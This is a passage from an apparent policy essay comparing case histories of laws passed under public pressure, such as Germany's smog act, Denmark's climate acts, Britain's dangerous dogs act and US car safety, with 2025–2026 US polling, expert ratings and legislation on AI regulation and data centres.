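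In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. That advice would suit a bag ban, which otherwise seems closer to Werfel's checklist than to the ministers' trains. The ban requires ordinary shoppers to change a habit, shows them progress every time they pay, and demands nothing of politicians in particular.

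### How far the results carry

The kind of crowding out that Werfel studied looks weak when researchers combine many experiments. Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, pooled 77 results from studies in which people took up one green behaviour and the researchers then measured something else. On average, support for environmental policy fell by only 0.01 standard deviations and other green behaviour by 0.03, while stated intentions to do other green things rose slightly, by 0.17.

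*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated this analysis with 26,613 participants, but only for intentions and behaviour. It found strong evidence that one green behaviour has no effect on another, and at most a small positive effect on intentions. The paper implies that about 17 of the 77 earlier results concerned policy support, so the average for policy is based on few results. An average near zero could also result from opposite effects that cancel out.

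*Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* measured willingness to sign an environmental petition, which is closer to political action. Doing a first green task, whether easy or hard, did not change this willingness, although people who did the task were more likely to sign. Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg (2021), in *Pro-environmental behaviour and support for environmental policy as expressions of pro-environmental motivation*, explain such correlations by suggesting that people who care about the environment both act in greener ways and support stronger policy. Gao (2019) more optimistically found that adopting low-carbon technology improved people's attitudes to climate change.

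These pooled results do not contradict the 2019 experiments, which tested policies rather than people's own behaviour. With them included, though, the popular worry that recycling makes people complacent has weaker support than Werfel's result alone suggests. The evidence that one policy can reduce support for another is stronger, but the carbon tax experiments came from a single team and used only one pair of climate policies.

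These experiments measure what people say, usually within minutes of reading a paragraph. A respondent who stops supporting a carbon tax in a survey loses nothing, and no opponent is spending money to change the respondent's mind. Tallent and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture counter-arguments or tell whether the effects would last. They add that a government that offered only gestures year after year might make voters more cynical and so harden opposition. A survey would not detect this, and only the history of actual laws can show whether a weak first rule led to a stronger one.

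Nearly all the experiments also concern climate change, where people have long heard about both small personal actions and large taxes. The main exception is the work on pensions, which had similar results.

### Experiments on AI policy

Direct tests of whether small AI rules reduce or increase support for larger ones are hard to find. The closest experiments measure which rules people prefer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people in seven countries saw pairs of possible regulations that differed in several features at once. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation,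 but trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

These answers show what people choose when researchers present all the options together. Voters, however, encounter rules one at a time, often after a company has announced its own commitment. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people's preference for government authority might weaken once they hear that every leading developer has published a safety plan. Researchers could test this by showing such plans to half of a sample before asking everyone about a licensing law.

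*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both mild and strict AI regulation, while people who trusted AI more tended to be less supportive of government intervention. A visible measure such as a label might therefore lower support for a stricter law if it made people feel safer with AI, or raise support if it made the government look competent. The survey found only correlations, so these effects are a guess.

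## Case histories of laws passed under public pressure

A law can take years to succeed or fail, and six laws from Germany, Denmark, Britain and the United States allow a longer view than survey experiments do. Five passed while the public was demanding action, and three of those were strong and two were weak. The sixth passed in a quiet period and was also weak.

### Newig's test

Newig calls a law symbolic if its makers could expect, when they passed it, that it would do little about the problem but bring them considerable political benefit. Political usefulness alone does not make a law symbolic, because an effective law can also be popular. He leaves out laws that merely proclaim a value and impose no duties, since they involve no deception.

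In *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung*, the longer German study behind that article, Newig (2003) estimates a law's expected effect by checking whether its provisions match its stated aim and could achieve it, whether officials can enforce them, and whether people are likely to obey. He estimates the political benefit mainly by whether the law relieved the government of pressure to act. He also interviewed politicians and officials about what they had intended.

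Because the test depends on expectations, a law that fails does not count as symbolic if its makers expected it to work. Newig's third case, a German waste law of 1994, was almost as ineffective as the smog law described below, but he rates it as less symbolic because its makers believed it would work. Motives are hard to establish, however, and people who helped write a failed law have reason to remember their intentions as good.

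Newig, like the formal models, assumes that politicians and voters pursue their own interests. He expects symbolic laws when the public sees a serious problem but a real remedy would cost more than it is worth. He also thinks they are more likely when interests conflict, because a government can satisfy one side with a law's wording and the other with its substance. The same is true when a problem is too complex for voters to judge, or when the rules would have to bind a large and varied group.

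### Germany's summer smog

Ground-level ozone forms in strong sunlight from nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, which come largely from traffic, industry and solvents. It irritates the eyes and airways of sensitive people. In a 1993 poll, 72% of Germans supported banning traffic from urban areas when ozone exceeded a set limit. In a 1994 poll, 86% supported speed limits during summer smog.

Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995 included a driving ban that hardly ever applied. The Bundestag environment committee's report on the bill, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (1995), lists the conditions. Three measuring stations more than 50 km apart had to record 240 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre over an hour on the same day, and forecasters had to expect the same the next day. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, now describes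 240 micrograms as a health risk for the whole population and uses a threshold of 180 to protect the most sensitive people. At 180, the act only required officials to ask drivers to leave their cars at home.

The government first proposed a limit of 270. The committee lowered it to 240, and the opposition welcomed the change. But the committee also required the three stations to be within 100 km of each other instead of 300 km, which made a ban less likely. Anyone could follow the change in the limit, but few voters would have understood the change in distance.

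The act let cars with low emissions keep driving, which made sense because cars without catalytic converters caused more than 80% of the exhaust pollution from cars. But it also exempted commuters with no reasonable alternative, farm vehicles and lorries carrying perishable goods, and it let road authorities exempt other groups. Many diesel lorries counted as clean for their first five years on the road.

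The ban first applied on 12 August 1998, but its exemptions made it ineffective, according to Das Parlament, a newspaper that covers the German parliament. The act expired at the end of 1999.

The summer smog act did have a political effect. Newig found that press coverage of summer smog dropped abruptly after the act passed, whereas interest in environmental issues usually fades more slowly. He concludes that the act caused the drop. But hot weather increases both ozone and news about ozone, so a cool summer or two could account for some of the drop.

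It is less clear that the act displaced anything better. The Free Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, argued that speed limits would have a negligible effect on ozone. The opposition Social Democrats said the limits would cut peaks by 17%, while the Greens wanted them but admitted the effect would not be very large. The committee's majority said a lasting cut in the pollutants that form ozone mattered most, and Germany was already pursuing one through catalytic converters and cleaner fuel. The act therefore fits Newig's definition of a symbolic law well, but it is weaker evidence of drift.

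### Germany's power stations

Germany's Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants of 1983 also followed a public alarm. From 1981, newspapers reported that acid rain was killing the country's forests. The ordinance limited the sulphur dioxide and other pollutants that power stations and large industrial boilers could emit, and it covered existing plants as well as new ones. Operators had to clean up an old plant within about five years or close it after a limited number of operating hours.

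Sulphur dioxide emissions from West German power stations fell by more than three quarters within about ten years. The 1995 committee also partly credited the ordinance with a large fall in nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The ordinance probably did more to reduce summer smog than the Summer Smog Act did.

Several things made this law easier to get right. Officials had been drafting it since 1977, so a serious proposal was ready when the public became alarmed. Companies in Japan and the United States already used equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. The rule applied to a limited number of sites, where inspectors could measure what left the chimney. The economics ministry backed the electricity companies, but farmers and forest owners, who were losing money, organised against them with the support of the agriculture and interior ministries.

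The alarm was exaggerated, since Germany's forests did not die. Kuran and Sunstein might call it an availability cascade, but the rule it produced was worth having because sulphur pollution also damages lungs, lakes and buildings. Pressure over something visible led to an effective measure that was largely hidden, since voters could not see the gas and few would have noticed the new equipment.

### Denmark's two climate acts

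Denmark passed climate acts under different amounts of pressure in 2014 and 2020, which allows a comparison within one country. Nash and Steurer (2019) examined the first in *Taking stock of Climate Change Acts in Europe*. The 2014 act contained no numerical target and only aimed for a "low-emissions society" by 2050. The numerical target, a 40% cut by 2020, was in a separate government plan. When a new government took office in 2015, its climate minister suggested that 37% would be more acceptable, and the target lapsed without a vote to repeal it.

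The act did require the government to report to parliament every year, and it created an independent Climate Council to advise ministers. Both survived the change of government.

Nash and Steurer (2022), in *From symbolism to substance*, compare how Denmark's 2014 and 2020 climate acts came about. New governments proposed both acts after elections, but the 2014 act attracted little attention and lost political momentum early. In 2019, campaigners used a citizens' initiative to demand a climate law, and the parties then competed over climate policy in that year's election. The issue stayed political while the parties negotiated the details, which Nash and Steurer conclude did much to make the 2020 act substantive.

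Eight parties, from the Red-Green Alliance on the left to the Danish People's Party on the right, agreed on Denmark's new climate law in December 2019. It set a binding target of cutting emissions 70% from 1990 levels by 2030. Dyrhauge explains in *The new Danish climate law* that parliament can remove a climate minister who makes too little progress. A 2021 amendment added a target of a 50 to 54% cut for 2025, according to Climate Policy Radar's *The Climate Act*.

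This is the strongest evidence here against the simple claim that public pressure produces symbolic laws. The law with a vocal public behind it had more substance than the low-key law, which was symbolic. This also fits Edelman's account, in which a law loses its force once the public relaxes.

There are other possible explanations. The Paris climate agreement came between the two acts. Danish industry associations were asking for more ambitious climate measures, so the government faced less resistance than a regulator normally does. The first act may also have helped. In October 2019 the Climate Council published recommendations for a new climate law. The 2020 act then doubled the council's funds and let it choose its own chair, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Climate Act*. A year earlier, the opposition had accused the government of removing the previous chair for political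 reasons.

Nash and Steurer call the 2020 act substantive based on what it obliges governments to do, not on its effect on emissions. Dyrhauge pointed out at the time that the deal included no money and postponed the hard decisions on farming and transport. In 2024 Denmark agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030, which few governments have been willing to try. The agreement suggests that the target was having some effect.

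### Britain's dangerous dogs

In May 1991, after several maulings, including one of a six-year-old girl in Bradford, British newspapers demanded action against pit bull terriers. The Dangerous Dogs Bill passed all its stages in the House of Commons in a single day in June, and most of the act was in force by August. It banned the breeding and sale of four types of fighting dog. People who already had one could keep it only if they registered and neutered it and muzzled it in public. The act also made it an offence to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control in a public place.

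The ban on certain types of dog attracted most of the attention and caused most of the trouble. The pit bull is not a recognised breed in Britain, so courts spent years hearing arguments about the shape of individual dogs. The law required owners to prove that their dogs were not pit bulls.

Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996) compared bites treated at one urban emergency department in the three months before the act with those treated in the same months two years later. Dogs caused about 74% of bites by animals or people before the act and 73% afterwards. The types of dog the act targeted caused only a small minority of bites in both periods. One hospital is a small sample, but if the banned types cause few bites, even a perfectly enforced ban could not prevent many.

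Tulloch and colleagues (2021) found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018, mostly because of an increase among adults. The study could not show what would have happened without the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, and the number of dogs may also have grown. But there was no general fall in serious bites over this period to credit to the act. At the end of 2023, after a series of deaths, the government added the XL Bully to the list of banned types. This large relative of the pit bull had become popular while it was still legal, so the original ban had not stopped people from owning similar dogs.

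Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood used Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 to ask whether politicians respond to media storms by reflex. They compared Britain with Germany, where dogs killed a boy in Hamburg in 2000. Public pressure explains well why both governments acted so quickly, but it explains much less about the rules they chose, which also depended on each country's institutions and on ideas already in circulation. Hood, writing with Robert Baldwin and Henry Rothstein, also questioned whether the act failed as plainly as its reputation suggests, since that depends on what it was expected to do. If the aim was to make pit bulls rare, it had some success.

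The act is a doubtful case in Newig's terms, because ministers gained from acting fast but may well have believed that removing fighting dogs would make people safer. Lin would probably call it a pipe dream. The act is a clearer example of drift than the Summer Smog Act because a better alternative was available. Animal charities had wanted a national register of all dogs, which would have made it easier to hold any owner responsible, but the government had defeated the idea in parliament a year earlier.

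### America's car safety law

The United States passed its car safety law under similar public pressure. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader had accused carmakers of selling dangerous designs. In March 1966, the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act within months, with no recorded votes against it in either house.

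The law required the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. Officials issued the first standards early in 1967, borrowing many from rules the government already applied to the cars it bought. The standards required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver. Most buyers would never notice a collapsing steering column, but the number of road deaths was public.

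Road deaths in the United States fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014. This drop is not good evidence that the 1966 federal car safety law worked, because the rate had already been falling for decades. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal road safety agency, instead compared how often people died in cars built shortly before and after manufacturers introduced each safety feature. In 2015 he estimated that such features had saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes features that companies added voluntarily, and the gain from seat belts depended heavily on later state laws requiring people to wear them. But the 1966 law would be a large success even if it accounted for only a small fraction of the lives saved.

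The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that this cancelled out the benefit of car safety rules. Most later research has found that drivers offset only part of the benefit.

The law also drifted later. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency largely gave up writing new standards in the 1970s and turned to ordering recalls of defective cars. Judges, who did not have to please voters, had pushed it in this direction by striking down some of its standards. Recalls attract news coverage and are easy to count, but Mashaw and Harfst found little evidence that recalls made the roads safer.

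### Organised interests

The public may matter less than it seems, and the companies that a law regulates may decide how much of it survives. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued more precisely that when a rule spreads its benefits thinly over everyone and concentrates its costs on one industry, the industry has far more reason to fight the rule than any citizen has to defend it. Wilson thought that such laws pass only when somebody like Nader uses a scandal to rouse the public. On this view, public pressure gives a safety law its strength, and drift begins when the pressure stops.

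*Testing theories of policy growth* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues, 2024) compared the influence of the public and organised groups on a larger scale. It covered environmental policy in 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2020 and counted each new combination of a target, such as emissions from factories, and an instrument, such as a tax or a standard. The average country had 40 of these combinations in 1976 and 115 in 2020.

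They then estimated what made a government more likely to add another. Corporatism, in which governments regularly negotiate policy with national associations of employers, unions and other groups, raised the chance by about 80%, while greater public demand raised it by only about 20%. Both figures roughly compare a country a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three quarters of the way up. Close elections made no detectable difference.

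The finding about elections is hard to reconcile with the theory that politicians produce rules to impress voters. If that were the main reason for new rules, governments at risk of losing office should pass more of them. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues suggest that environmental rules may affect voters' lives too indirectly to help much in a campaign.

Organised interests also had more influence over "soft" measures, such as subsidies and voluntary schemes, than over "hard" ones, such as bans and taxes. Corporatism raised the chance of a new soft measure by 190%, but that of a hard one by only 60%. This is consistent with organised groups steering governments away from rules that would cost the groups money. Public demand also favoured soft measures, but the gap was smaller: it raised the chance of a soft measure by 40% and that of a hard one by 20%.

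The study is much broader than any case history, but it counts policies without measuring what they achieve, so the Summer Smog Act could add as much to a country's total as the rule for power stations. Corporatism describes how a government deals with organised groups, including unions and environmentalists, and is a poor measure of how hard a particular industry lobbied against a particular law. The researchers measured public demand by how often party manifestos mentioned the environment, with estimates for the years between elections, so a sudden alarm like the one over dogs in 1991 would barely affect this measure.

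Organised interests had a mixed record in the six cases. In Germany, lobbyists and voters both helped to weaken the Summer Smog Act. Carmakers fiercely opposed temporary speed limits because they feared a precedent for a general limit on motorways, and the Act contained none, although 86% of people had told pollsters they wanted them. The Act also exempted commuters, which protected millions of ordinary voters, many of whom had presumably told the same pollsters that they supported a traffic ban.

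Industry pressure cannot explain the Dangerous Dogs Act, since no powerful industry sold pit bulls. In 1966, the car industry, one of the largest in America, kept criminal penalties out of the car safety law but failed to stop the law from passing.

### The six cases compared

| Law | Public pressure | Could voters see the outcome? | Ready technical remedy | Agency able to inspect | Regulated industry | Result |
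|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety, 1966 | High | Yes, in yearly death counts | Yes | Yes, few carmakers | Strong, but in disgrace | Many lives saved |
| German power stations, 1983 | High | Partly, in the state of forests | Yes | Yes, at the chimney | Strong, with organised opponents | Large fall in sulphur pollution |
| British dogs, 1991 | Very high, but brief | Only the worst attacks | No reliable way to identify types | Weak | None | No clear fall in bites |
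| German smog, 1995 | High in summer | Hardly | Only slow ones | Weak, millions of drivers | Strong | No effect on ozone |
| Danish climate, 2014 | Low | Only in official figures | Partly | Council could only advise | Unclear | Council survived, target lapsed |
| Danish climate, 2020 | High and sustained | Only in official figures | Partly | Parliament and a stronger council | Partly supportive | Binding targets, emissions result still to come |

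Public pressure was high for both the best and the worst laws in the table, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. The two laws with the clearest material success had a ready remedy and few companies to inspect. The two that failed had to change the behaviour of millions of drivers or dog owners, and officials had no good way to do it. That fits Newig's expectation about large and varied groups.

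The six cases show that public pressure does not always produce symbolic laws, and that a law can fail without an industry to weaken it. Six cases are too few to show how often public pressure leads to weak laws. The table also has five features that might explain the results. Even if each could only be present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and six laws can cover at most six of them. A ready remedy and an able inspector appear together in the table, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

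The choice of cases is another problem. Newig picked his two as model examples of symbolic and effective legislation, and the dog law and the car law are famous because people regard one as a blunder and the other as a triumph. Whoever judged the entries in the table also knew how each case ended, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that a remedy was ready. A fairer sample would start with public alarms instead of laws, because some alarms lead to no law and so never become case histories.

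## What the public asks for on AI, what experts rate highest and what became law

If public pressure pushes legislators toward visible AI rules, voters should either be asking for such rules or be willing to settle for them. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough since 2025 to test whether voters are asking for them, although the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

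### Support for rules in general

In 2025, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% put speed first (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological rivalry between countries. The pollsters did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

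Support was at least as broad a year later. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

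Answers like these put pressure on politicians to act but don't specify a policy, since almost any bill with "safety" in its title might satisfy a voter who wants guardrails. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Thirty-nine percent of Labow's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a party that looked competent might gain a good deal. In Mani and Mukand's model, the prospect of such a gain leads politicians to favor results that voters can judge.

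### When people have to choose

Few pollsters make people choose between labels, limits on children's use, testing before release, shutdown powers and a pause. The closest equivalent is a series of two-way choices in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Most questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. The institute favours regulation and recruited its sample from opt-in web panels, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

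Support for stopping development depends heavily on what else is on offer.

| Poll | Choices offered | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
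| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, could truthfully report that most Americans support one. An opponent could also truthfully report that only one in five prefer a ban to standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down. The drop in support when standards are offered resembles the one in the carbon tax experiments, where an easier option drew people away from the tax. This doesn't show that the easier option did harm here, because mandatory standards might be the better policy.

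A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems is one of the most popular measures and one of the vaguest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that these systems should have one, but the question didn't specify a mechanism or a cost. The institute notes that researchers use the idea to cover limits on specialised chips, cutting off access to a model already in use, and switching off a data centre's power. Legislators could require any of these, or something much weaker, and still cite the poll as support.

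Support may also depend on who proposes a measure. In May, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters about a plan that President Trump was considering, under which the government would test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. A month later the AI Policy Institute found 65% support among Republicans for national security testing by the government. The questions differed in other ways and the second poll included only about 340 Republicans, so the president's name may explain only part of the gap.

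The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports on voters who had to choose between two priorities for Congress, guardrails to protect children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" or stopping state laws that could burden technology companies. The result shows that voters want to protect children, which was predictable, but not whether they would put this ahead of testing frontier models.

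People also give different answers about who should be in charge. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), slightly more gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The same people could hold both views, since they may want companies to behave well and officials to make sure that they do.

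Nearly every measure gets high support when a poll asks only whether people support or oppose it, so these questions are of little use for ranking measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% would make companies publish their safety test results, 89% would require independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that it found to pose a risk. Answers differed more when Gallup asked who should test AI systems, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies.

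When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI developer Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to answer. Still, support for AI measures does not seem to collapse when people hear arguments against them. In the summer of 2025 the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults briefings with arguments for and against several measures. Afterwards 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024.

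### Expert ratings

The most useful expert ranking comes from Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They collected 27 measures from earlier research and asked 76 experts how well each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They also asked the experts which combination of measures they would prefer.

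Three measures came out on top:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- audits of a model by outsiders before release
- risk assessments before release

More than 60% of the experts agreed that each of the three measures would be effective in all four areas, and more than 40% included each one in their preferred combination. All three apply to the developer, and an ordinary user of the product would not notice them.

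Experts, like the public, agree with most proposals, so it matters which ones they rate highest. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts about 50 statements on what leading AI developers should do, and on average the experts agreed with all of them. Outside audits and pre-release risk assessments each had 98% support. A later survey by O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, so it offers little guidance on which laws to pass.

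These ratings are opinions about what would work, and nobody has checked them against outcomes. Experts who test models for a living may well overrate testing. Some highly rated measures could also lead developers to comply on paper without improving safety, if the auditor depends on the developer for work or access.

The public and experts agree more on AI than on climate change, where people rank recycling far above flying less. But this comparison makes the public look better than it should, because the polling methods differ. Goldwert and colleagues had people rank climate actions against one another, while most AI pollsters described a measure that specialists had already thought of and asked for a yes or no. Nobody knows how many voters would think of outside audits unprompted.

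### What legislatures passed

Thirty-eight American states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many of them concern fairly narrow matters, such as how state agencies use AI, so counts by type are more informative than the total.

Chatbots are the most active area of AI legislation. As of August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states and tracked another 98 bills in 34 states. Of the 16 laws, 14 require some notice or reminder, usually that the user is talking to a machine. Twelve require repeated reminders, in most cases every three hours, and eight of these set separate reminders for minors. Maine's law requires only the notice.

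By Ballotpedia's count, 47 states had passed at least one law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person) by mid-2025. Most of these laws deal with sexual images or election material. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

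Laws on the most powerful models are far rarer. California passed one in September 2025, and Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists others on developers' safety duties in New York and Illinois, as well as a Virginia measure on independent verification organisations. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

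Visible rules do not always pass easily. Steptoe's tracker covers selected bills in five states, and every enacted law on its August list concerns developers or independent verification. At least ten bills that mainly required a notice or a label failed in Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, including one that would have required a disclosure on the cover of books written with AI. However, the list leaves out California's and New York's chatbot laws. Notice requirements passed when they concerned chatbots and children, but often failed when they covered advertising, customer service or publishing.

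The table compares the three lists.

| Measure | Public support | Expert rating in Uuk and colleagues | Laws by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing or audits before release | 89% (Verasight) | One of the top three | Rare; Virginia has a measure on independent verifiers |
| Published test results, incident reports | 89% for publishing results | Incident reporting is in the top three | Developer laws in a few states |
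| Power to block a model, off switch | 80% and 86% | Outside the top three | Bills in Congress |
| Pause or ban on stronger models | 21% to nearly two thirds | Outside the top three | Bills in Congress |
| Protecting children who use chatbots | About nine in ten, against a weak alternative | Outside the four risk areas | Separate reminders for minors in 8 chatbot laws |
| Notice that a chatbot is a machine | Seldom compared with other measures | Outside the top three | 14 of 16 chatbot laws |
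| Deepfake rules | Seldom compared with other measures | Overlaps with one risk area, democracy | 47 states and a federal law |

The public and the experts both favor outside testing of AI and publishing the results. Voters also support off switches and pauses in some poll wordings, but the experts did not put either among their top three measures. The laws don't closely match either group's priorities. Few of them require outside testing, and few pollsters have compared the most common requirement in the chatbot laws with the alternatives.

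This mix partly fits the theory of drift. A notice costs little, voters can see it, and a legislature can pass it within months of an alarming story. The stories were about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and identifiable victims like these start availability cascades. But the theory also suggests that voters ask for the visible rule, and there is little sign of that in the polls. Voters asked for something to be done, and legislators decided that it would be a notice.

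Two other explanations don't involve drift. Chatbot laws are meant to protect children and lonely people from a product they use every day, while Uuk and colleagues asked about weapons and power grids, so a legislature could sensibly want both kinds of rule. The number of laws also doesn't measure their importance. Fourteen states may need 14 notice laws to cover their own residents, but a single Californian law reaches most of the leading American developers, because they are based there or do business there.

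### Congress in late 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by the autumn of 2026, although it had several bills. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as they stood in mid-September. The Republican senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Republican Josh Hawley had a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and worker protections.

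Senators of both parties told the Associated Press that none of these would advance. Republican Rick Scott pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security. Democrat Mark Warner gave a more general reason: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said that AI development should slow down, and Elon Musk agreed, so the industry was not the obvious obstacle, at least in public.

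Democrats were also split between compromise and sweeping rules, and in June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft plan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The competing federal proposals differed on whether review of the most capable models should be voluntary and whether states should keep their own AI laws.

Bills on chatbots and children got further. By August the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Republican Ted Cruz, and the Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Democrat Edward Markey. All three include a notice that the chatbot is not human, according to Gluck and Fryc. Congress was therefore making the most progress on the same kind of rule as the states, and it still had no timetable for frontier models.

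The November election may change this. Democrats will control Congress from January, and their leaders argue that the pace of AI development demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in December, AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were in committee and members had formed a bipartisan AI caucus. Sanders had called for a pause on advanced AI.

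### The votes against data centres

Voters decided one AI question directly on 3 November 2026, when they sided against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in nearly every local ballot on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

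Data centres are a highly visible AI risk because they stand at the edge of town and use the same water and electricity as their neighbours. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed having one in their community, for reasons that included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Before the November votes, campaigners also complained about air pollution.

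Opposition to data centres has grown without a matching rise in demand for AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of about 1,330 adults in February and March and about 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% overall and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that most of the new opponents were worried about their own town.

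Some voters, however, seem to oppose data centres because they are worried about AI itself. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them without AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, security standards and help for workers. About a third of the ban's supporters therefore appeared willing to accept data centres if the government regulated the AI run in them. The package combined AI safety with job protection, so the poll can't show which part persuaded them.

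A local ban on data centres is a reasonable way to meet voters' main aims, because it keeps noise, fumes and demand for water away from the town that passes it. It does less about electricity prices, the most common complaint, because of leakage like that seen with California's thicker bags. A data centre in the next county may draw on the same grid and push up the same bills.

A local ban on data centres can do very little about the risk from AI models themselves. A developer can train the same model elsewhere, and the ban does not change how the developer tests it, who may use it or what happens if it causes harm. If enough places refused data centres, construction would slow and computing would cost more, which might delay more capable models. Some campaigners want that delay, including Sanders, who called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy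 time to catch up. But a delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to improve safety, and construction might move to countries with weaker rules.

The votes are therefore a poor example of symbolic policy. People had a local problem, chose a measure that mostly fits it, and will be able to see whether it worked. The danger is that politicians will treat the votes as an answer to the wider worry about AI. Greg Landsman, a congressman from Ohio, is already planning a large data centre bill for the next Congress, combining proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. It would compete for legislative time with bills on frontier models.

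### Lobbying in two bills

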